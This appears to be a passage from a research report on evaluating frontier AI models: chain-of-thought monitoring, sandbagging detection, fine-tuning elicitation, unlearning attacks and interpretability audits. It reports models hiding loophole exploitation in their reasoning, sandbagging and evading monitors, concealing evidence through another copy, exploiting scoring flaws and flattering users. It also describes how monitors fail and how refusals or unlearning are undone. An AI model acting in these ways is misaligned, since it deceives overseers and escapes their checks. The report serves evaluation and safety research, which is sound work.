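All of these uses assume that a model's written reasoning is related to how it reaches its answer, but a good deal of research shows that this reasoning can omit important influences. In a typical experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, find that the hint changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. In an experiment closer to risk evaluators' concerns, Anthropic trained models on tasks with loopholes. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of this 2025 work, reports that the models learned to exploit the loopholes but in most cases almost never mentioned doing so.

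METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* replies that safety work may not need a full account of the model's thinking. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that require memory or planning. A model can use a simple hint without a scratchpad, so it is unsurprising that the text doesn't mention the hint. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. It found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it.

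That defence now needs a qualification. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families on questions too hard for them to answer without reasoning. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then varied one detail of the question, such as a patient's sex, and compared the results. If the model gives the answer with probability *p*₁ when the detail is present and *p*₀ when it is absent, the detail must have influenced at least

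*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of those answers. For example, if the rates are 50% and 40%, the detail influenced at least a fifth of them. Reasoning that mentions the influence less often than that has left some of it out.

On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

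The two findings are compatible, because written reasoning can be necessary for one part of a task and not for another. A model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model must spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is meant to detect, though they have not tested this. METR's harder clues were probably of that kind. By the same logic, a monitor should have a good chance of detecting a model working out a complicated attack, and a much poorer chance of detecting a slight inclination to try less hard. The experiments used harmless questions as a stand-in for misconduct, so how often monitors would miss real misconduct in this way remains unknown.

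### Training pressure and GPT-6 Astra

Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that reading current models' reasoning works for detecting misbehaviour, but warned that it may be fragile under different training methods, different data or even further scaling. An outside evaluator can't tell from a transcript whether a developer penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, so they have to ask the developer.

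OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Most of the decline in disclosure came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. On most of the tests, the gap between the models nearly closed when GPT-6 Astra reasoned at greater length.

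OpenAI tested how well models can control their written reasoning by giving them instructions about it, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, GPT-6 Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly. When told to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, it could evade even monitors built to catch sandbagging.

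OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning, yet the model's control over that reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. A developer's assurance that it did not train against the chain of thought is therefore useful but not conclusive. Fortune (2026) also reported that part of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the original report, in The Information, had caused undue alarm. OpenAI was also quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain the increase in control.

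OpenAI stressed that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it told GPT-6 Astra to evade, and that overall the model violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. It found no sign that the model could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. In a test of sabotage in OpenAI's codebase, a specialised monitor with access to actions as well as reasoning caught nearly all attempts. Still, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

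### What clean reasoning is worth

If a model writes out a plan to cheat and then carries it out, the evaluator has strong evidence. A transcript without such a plan is weaker evidence that the model is honest, and how much weaker depends on how well the model can control its written reasoning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging on a test, and a monitor catches 85% of sandbagging and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. If the monitor flags nothing, the chance of sandbagging falls to 1.7%. If the model can control its reasoning well enough that the same monitor catches only 20% of sandbagging, the chance falls only to 8.6%.

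METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents and shared them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

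When a model's written reasoning shows no sign of a dangerous plan, evaluators can partly check how strong that evidence is by switching the reasoning off and running the dangerous task again. If the model then fails, it probably needs written reasoning to do the task, and a plan would be hard to leave out of that reasoning entirely. If it succeeds, the lack of a visible plan is weak evidence about whether it would do the same thing in actual use. GPT-6 Astra can do far more without reasoning than earlier models could. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a setting without reasoning, so outside evaluators can run this check only if the company gives them special access to one.

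## What token probabilities and fine-tuning add

An evaluator who can only sample a model learns little about answers too rare to appear in the samples. Log-probabilities let the evaluator measure how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator see whether a skill that no prompt brought out appears after a little training.

### The probability of an answer nobody has seen

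Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software picks the next token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | prompt) = P(*t*₁ | prompt) × P(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | prompt, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

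The log-probability of the answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

If a dangerous answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given the prompt and the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. An evaluator who could only sample would need about a million tries, on average, to see it once, and would have a 99% chance of missing it in 10,000 samples. Yet if people sent that prompt 10 million times, the answer would appear about ten times. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can submit the prompt and the answer together, and the model computes the probabilities of all 20 tokens in one pass because it doesn't have to generate them one at a time.

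This works only if the interface allows it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between seeing the log-probabilities of the tokens a model outputs and seeing its scores for every possible next token. If evaluators see log-probabilities only for text the model has produced, they can't measure the probability of a rare answer unless the model produces it. To avoid this, they need to score text of their own, or to see all the scores at each step and follow the dangerous answer token by token.

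The one-in-a-million figure also applies only to one exact wording. If 10,000 different wordings gave the same dangerous instructions and each was as likely as the first, the model would give those instructions about 1% of the time. So the probability of a single wording is a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour. Adding the probabilities of several wordings raises the bound, but nobody can list every wording. The evaluator also has to know what a dangerous answer looks like before scoring one.

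Token probabilities are also harder to use with reasoning models, because their answers depend on the chain of thought that comes first. Scoring an answer straight after the prompt measures how likely the model is to give it without reasoning. To account for the reasoning, an evaluator has to sample many chains of thought and average the answer's probability over them, which requires some of the sampling the method was meant to avoid.

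### Less noise in benchmark scores

Probabilities also make ordinary test scores more precise. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct letter on a multiple-choice question, a single sampled answer scores either one or zero, but an evaluator who can see the probability can record 0.6 every time.

For a question that the model gets right with probability *p*, one sampled answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If a test has *n* questions drawn at random from a larger pool, the variance of the average score is

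[Var(*p*) + E(*p*(1 − *p*))] / *n*.

The first term exists because some questions are harder for the model than others, and the second because its answers are sampled at random. Reading the token probabilities removes the second term.

If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a pool and a 30% chance on the rest, its true score is 60%. On a test of 100 questions from this pool, sampling one answer per question gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, while using the model's probabilities of answering correctly gives 3.0. An evaluator limited to one sample per question would need 267 questions to match that. Taking ten samples per question would reduce the error to 3.2 points, but would require 1,000 answers instead of 100.

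The remaining three points depend on which questions happened to be in the test, and only more questions can reduce them. The method also needs a short answer specified in advance. A test with many steps, like AISI's Zero Energy, has no single text whose probability would show how likely the model is to succeed. Developers also have reason to be cautious about sharing token probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's architecture.

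Both uses measure the model in its current state. If training has led a model to refuse or answer badly, its token probabilities will reflect that and may show little sign of a skill it could use under other conditions.

### Why a few examples can bring out a skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill. A capability the model possesses is hidden from an evaluator who does not know a suitable prompt.

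A model may learn a skill during its main training and then learn, in a much shorter stage, not to use it in certain situations. Undoing that later training takes little information. A single correct program can be enough to shift a model that already codes well from giving poor answers to good ones, though it could not teach a model to code. Evaluators who fine-tune don't have to guess the right prompt, so their result is usually a better estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities.

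Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For coding, the strong model had 7 billion weights and the weak one 1 billion. They tried to recover the hidden skill without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with the password. The main tasks were coding, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each with 3,726 to 15,439 problems.

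On the three tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution. Training on reference explanations of coding mistakes never brought the model up to its performance with the password.

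The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of a real evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

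Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its better attempts. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining mistakes, but it did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so poor that few attempts were correct.

The locks in these experiments may have been unusually easy to open, because the researchers added them to finished models. In a test with tiny models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterward. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock designed to be harder to open, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. That study works mainly on the model's internals, but it also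 notes that writing the opening of the model's answer for it partly recovers the suppressed skill without any training.

### Skills that developers tried to remove

Researchers use passwords to hide a model's abilities in experiments, but developers have a practical reason to suppress knowledge. "Unlearning" is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has released, which produced 65 models with varying degrees of unlearning. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

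The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology for the original model and for the best result from four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
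| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator with only black-box access would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge almost completely, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. The fourth method in the table was much more resistant to fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model's writing was often not fluent.

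Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is informative even about models that attackers can reach only through prompts. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models they tested. AISI then supplied an attack that most of the research team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If fine-tuning fails to recover a skill, that is some evidence that undiscovered prompts will fail too. But all 65 models were derived from the same small model, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

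### Using training to look for sandbagging

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something, which an evaluator of a new model does not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI ran to see how much difference that makes. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to create false leads. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

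For its first 160 person-hours, the second team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three innocent ones of sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours with fine-tuning allowed. For each test, it chose one correct answer written by a stronger model and repeatedly trained the suspect model on that answer. This exposed one sandbagger the team had missed, but raised its score only to two out of five.

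Fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance of both sandbaggers, but the researchers confirmed this for the second one only after the game. That model underperformed only on a hacking test. Training it on other tests had not helped, and the team had run out of time to train it on hacking tasks. An evaluator who does not know where a model is sandbagging may therefore need a demonstration for every test that matters.

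Training also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. One improved by ten percentage points on a difficult science test after training on a single example, and so did a reference model, known not to be sandbagging, on another test. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that, in the short term, developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to establish why it scored badly before.

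They also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this recovered nothing. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, had found that this kind of training could unlock password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the tests.

A model that sandbagged for its own reasons could be harder to unlock than one with a planted password. It might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. It might also fail so consistently during reinforcement learning that there were no good answers to reward. Demonstrations for fine-tuning are also hard to obtain for open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to write a good example answer.

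### Revealing a skill or teaching it

One objection to fine-tuning is that if evaluators train a model on hacking exercises until it can hack, they may have taught it the skill rather than revealed an ability it already had.

Planting the skill answers the objection most clearly, because the password shows how much the model could do before the training. It also partly supports the objection. The model that sandbagged on the hacking test scored 13 points higher with its password, but about 35 points higher after training on one example. The lock can't explain the remaining 22 points or so, so the training must have either taught the model something useful for that test or drawn out ability it hadn't used even with the password.

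With a real model there is no password, so experimenters have to rely on less direct evidence. If training on four examples raises the score nearly as much as training on 512, the model probably had the skill already, since teaching a new skill would normally produce further gains. Improvement on material that the examples did not cover suggests the same. In the password experiments, demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others. Evaluators can also give the same training to a comparable model that is not hiding anything, to see how much improvement to expect from training alone. Without that comparison, they could mistake an ordinary training gain, like the ten-point rise in Taylor and colleagues' honest reference model, for a hidden skill.

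The unlearning results are less clear because Che and colleagues used biology papers for their strongest fine-tuning attacks, and some of the recovered knowledge could have come from those papers. But a single step on 64 examples is very little training for a gain of more than 25 points on a broad test, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

How much the distinction matters depends on who might misuse the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can teach it new skills as well as uncover existing ones, so the risk of releasing the weights includes dangerous skills that are easy to add. If outsiders can only send prompts, counting a skill that evaluators had to teach the model overstates the danger they pose, though the skill would still matter if someone stole the weights.

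### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the first of these situations in August 2025, when it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company cannot add safeguards to such a model or withdraw it after release. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the larger model, before releasing it, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

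One version of the model only had its refusals removed, and others had further training in each field. Removing the refusals brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero and left general ability intact. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the estimated expert level of 20%. Most of the overall gain in biology came from removing refusals and using a web browser. The biology version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite training aimed at that weakness.

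Cybersecurity training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Training on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The trained model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set.

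OpenAI compared these versions with its o3 model, which it had judged below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. The cybersecurity version also scored below o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

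This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model, which would have produced a score of zero on the threat questions without showing why. It is still an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have produced further gains.

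### METR's check on the method

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise these experiments before it ran the final versions. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

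METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. In earlier testing, o3 had beaten the expert level on the other three biology evaluations but not on this one, so OpenAI's judgement could depend heavily on it, and METR asked for extra checks. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely and published results that separated refusals from lack of ability.

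OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, presumably because it treated one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. The recommendation was that OpenAI state clearly what result would count as High. OpenAI replied that it weighs many kinds of evidence together. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not tell METR what they were.

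METR could improve the elicitation without doing any fine-tuning, because it could see OpenAI's methods. But an outsider who does not know the threshold cannot check whether the result fell below it. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's runs, so its review supports the conclusion that the method was sound more strongly than the conclusion that nothing was missed.

### Who gets this access

Anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 or Llama 3 and read its token probabilities. Outside evaluators of closed models can often do neither, according to Charnock and colleagues. Public reports don't give enough detail to reliably list the developers that allow more access.

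Some closed models have commercial fine-tuning services, such as the one Charnock and colleagues mention for GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform. But they want evaluators to have unfiltered fine-tuning before release. A service that screens out harmful training data would exclude many of the demonstrations that an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs.

More developers have reported sharing helpful-only or base models, and for gpt-oss, much of the effect of fine-tuning in biology came from removing refusals. But a helpful-only model may still underperform without refusing, as the two sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' game did after being trained not to refuse.

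## What access to weights and internal activity adds

Evaluators who fine-tune a model still judge it by its answers, but with access to its internals they can also study the computation that produces those answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. People can rarely interpret a single activation, but many concepts correspond to a particular combination of activations, called a direction. Evaluators can measure how strongly a direction is present while the model runs, or change its strength and observe the effect.

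### Probes

A linear probe is a formula that estimates from a model's activations whether some property is present, such as deception. It computes a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of coefficients of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding up the results. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) then turns the score into a probability. To fit a probe, evaluators collect activations from examples with and without the property, and choose the *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups.

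Suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the fitted probe had coefficients of 2 and −1 and a constant of −4. The score would be 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

Probes take little compute to run, but training them requires labelled examples, and nobody has a collection of confirmed lies by a new model. Taylor and colleagues describe how the detection team in AISI's sandbagging game used role-play instead. The team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this instruction with a true or false statement, and trained a probe to distinguish the two instructions. It then ran the probe on the model's test answers, hoping that deliberate mistakes would resemble the dishonest role-play.

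A high score shows that evaluators can read the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A low score can also be informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might slant its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was talking to, that would be stronger evidence against slanting than a set of sampled answers. The failure of a linear probe is weaker evidence than the failure of every classifier, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

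Evaluators can also track activity along a direction through a long transcript. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's attempt at an impossible proof. Activity along a direction Anthropic labels "desperate" rose as attempts failed, dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, and jumped when it briefly expressed doubt that this would work. In some other transcripts, activity along such directions was high before the model exploited a flaw in how its task was scored. An evaluator with thousands of long transcripts could use measurements like these to choose which passages to read.

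### Decoding features

A probe can detect only what its makers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead. Researchers train one to break each list of activations into a sum,

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where every *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and nearly all the amounts *a* are zero for any given token. Another language model usually writes a label for each feature after looking at texts where it is active. The evaluator gets a list of labels, such as "programming errors" or "hedging", and has to work out what they imply about the model.

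Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that tools of this kind "don't speak for themselves" and introduces one that produces ordinary English. To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained two copies of the model together. One turns a list of activations into a short description, and the other rebuilds the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. In their tests, the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

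That percentage measures how much information a description carries, not whether its statements are true, and some are false. If a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, the description might mention a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens.

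The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. An outside evaluator with access to activations but not training data could have suspected this cause but not confirmed it.

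### Steering

Probes and features show what goes along with a behaviour. To test whether a direction affects the behaviour, evaluators can change it while the model is running. Adding a direction *v* at strength *α* gives

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

If *v* has length one, removing whatever the model already has of it gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

In the two-number example, subtracting the probe's coefficients from the activations changes them from 3 and 1 to 1 and 2. The probe's score falls to −4 and the probability to 2%. That drop is only arithmetic, and evaluators would need an experiment to find out whether the model behaves differently.

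A common way to find *v* is to compare the model's activations on two sets of prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made an "honesty" direction for a version of Llama 3.3 70B by subtracting the model's activations on dishonest responses from those on honest ones. They then added this direction to the activations at every token, at one layer in the middle of the model.

Steering can have side effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on a rhyming couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 was set to use the word "rabbit". They edited the description of the model's activations to mention a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations, and steered with the difference. This worked about half the time, but some of the successful completions were odd, including one that added a note about its own humour. Such damage is easy to see in a poem, but in a safety test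 an evaluator could mistake a similar disturbance for a change in the model's honesty.

### Searching with gradients

Gradients help evaluators find inputs that make a model fail. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether any prompt *x* can produce a forbidden answer *y*. They look for a prompt that reduces the loss *L* = −log P(*y* | *x*), which falls as the answer becomes more likely. The gradient measures how *L* would change with a small change to each number in the input.

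With an image, an evaluator can adjust every pixel slightly in the right direction and repeat. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words. One solution is to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another:

Δ*L* ≈ (*e*_new − *e*_old) · ∇*L*.

Each *e* is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input, and ∇*L* is the gradient at that position. A 20-token prompt and a 100,000-token vocabulary allow about two million single-token swaps. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of each one, so the evaluator needs to test only the most promising.

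Prompts found by gradient search often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were found by gradient search on downloadable models. Evaluators without access to a closed model's gradients can use the same method. But if an attack developed on another model fails, the closed model may still be vulnerable to one made specifically for it.

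Evaluators can also search for changes to the model's activations, rather than to the prompt, that make it fail. Casper and colleagues expect this to help with backdoors and deception. If the search finds such a change, the result is hard to interpret, since there may be no real prompt that produces those activations. It is more reassuring when the search finds nothing, because the evaluator has tried changes that users cannot make.

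### Four teams and one planted goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known test of whether these techniques help evaluators find things they would otherwise miss. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used during training, and to conceal that goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither and could only query the model.

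The result therefore can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. The sample is also small. If access had no effect and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

Later work partly separates the two explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to automated investigators with their tool for describing activations. These investigators did better than those with other tools, and could find the source of the problem without the training data. So internal access can be enough to uncover this particular goal. It remains unknown how a team with the data but not the weights would have done.

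### A correct probe that the team distrusted

The sandbagging game tested internal access without training data. Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, imitated a weaker model so closely that neither its transcripts nor its reactions to different prompts revealed the sandbagging. The deception probes did much better, with higher scores for Cedar on many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores were lower when they supplied the password that stopped the sandbagging.

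Yet the team put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at only 25%, and named it the only one of the five models fit to deploy. The team had reasons to doubt its probes. The opposing team had planted double negatives in two models, expecting them to set off the probes, and they did. A habit of repeating multiple-choice options also set them off. A harmless model scored high too, because the team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the team used a larger and more varied set.

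The probe didn't work at all on the second sandbagger. When the team told that model to underperform, the deception score did not rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe. Even Cedar's deception scores were puzzling in noughts and crosses, where they tended to be higher when it played well than when it deliberately blundered.

Taylor and colleagues tried other internal methods after the game, when they knew the answers. With sparse autoencoders, they found features for hedging, refusal and programming errors in the sandbagging models. But in an unmodified Llama model, the most active feature on the same tests was for refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An evaluator could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging.

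The researchers also added random noise to the models' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever was holding performance down. The best score under noise was on average 9.4% above the starting level on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 3.8% above it on other tasks, though results for the two groups overlapped a good deal. Noise had roughly doubled scores in an easier test, where the researchers simply told models in the prompt to sandbag. Strong results on an easy imitation of sandbagging may therefore reveal little about how useful a tool will be in harder cases.

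Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether real sandbagging would be easier or harder to detect. It might be easier because their models had learned to imitate a weaker model almost as a reflex, while a model that reasoned about deceiving its testers might show clearer internal signs. It might be harder because the rules barred the opposing team from training its models to evade internal detectors, which earlier research had shown to be possible.

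### AuditBench

For a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations on AI safety. Half the versions learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained every version not to confess to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

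An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This standard was generous, since a real audit team would have to check every wrong guess.

| What the investigator had | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
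| Chat and generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and a prewritten opening for the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. In each, a helper model writes many varied inputs, which the investigator rarely did well on its own. These tools still need more access than a public chat product allows, because the investigator must be able to make the model continue plain text, write the user's side of the conversation, or continue a reply that was started for it. Like editing a chain of thought, this requires a special interface but not the weights.

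The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

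Internal tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when specific legislation came up. The investigator noticed this in only one of 16 runs with chat, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. With either of two tools that used a helper model, however, it noticed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped the investigator find this. When the model was made to generate user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

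Often the tool produced the right clue but the investigator did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did more harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued these false confessions.

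These results come from one rather small model using the tools. A skilled person or a stronger model might make better use of the same clues. The design of the test also partly explains the success of the black-box tools. Raw text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that learned from documents and had the weaker training, probably because it resembles how they learned. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

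Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future system with a real hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a small, readable trace in a model's activations. A goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to detect with internal tools than the planted goals.

### Awareness that the model does not state

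Internal tools have had a clearer advantage in detecting when a model recognises that it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, using probes based on contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that converts activations into text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website of the model's system card, lists the results for each turn in Anthropic's behavioural tests.

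| Evidence of evaluation awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

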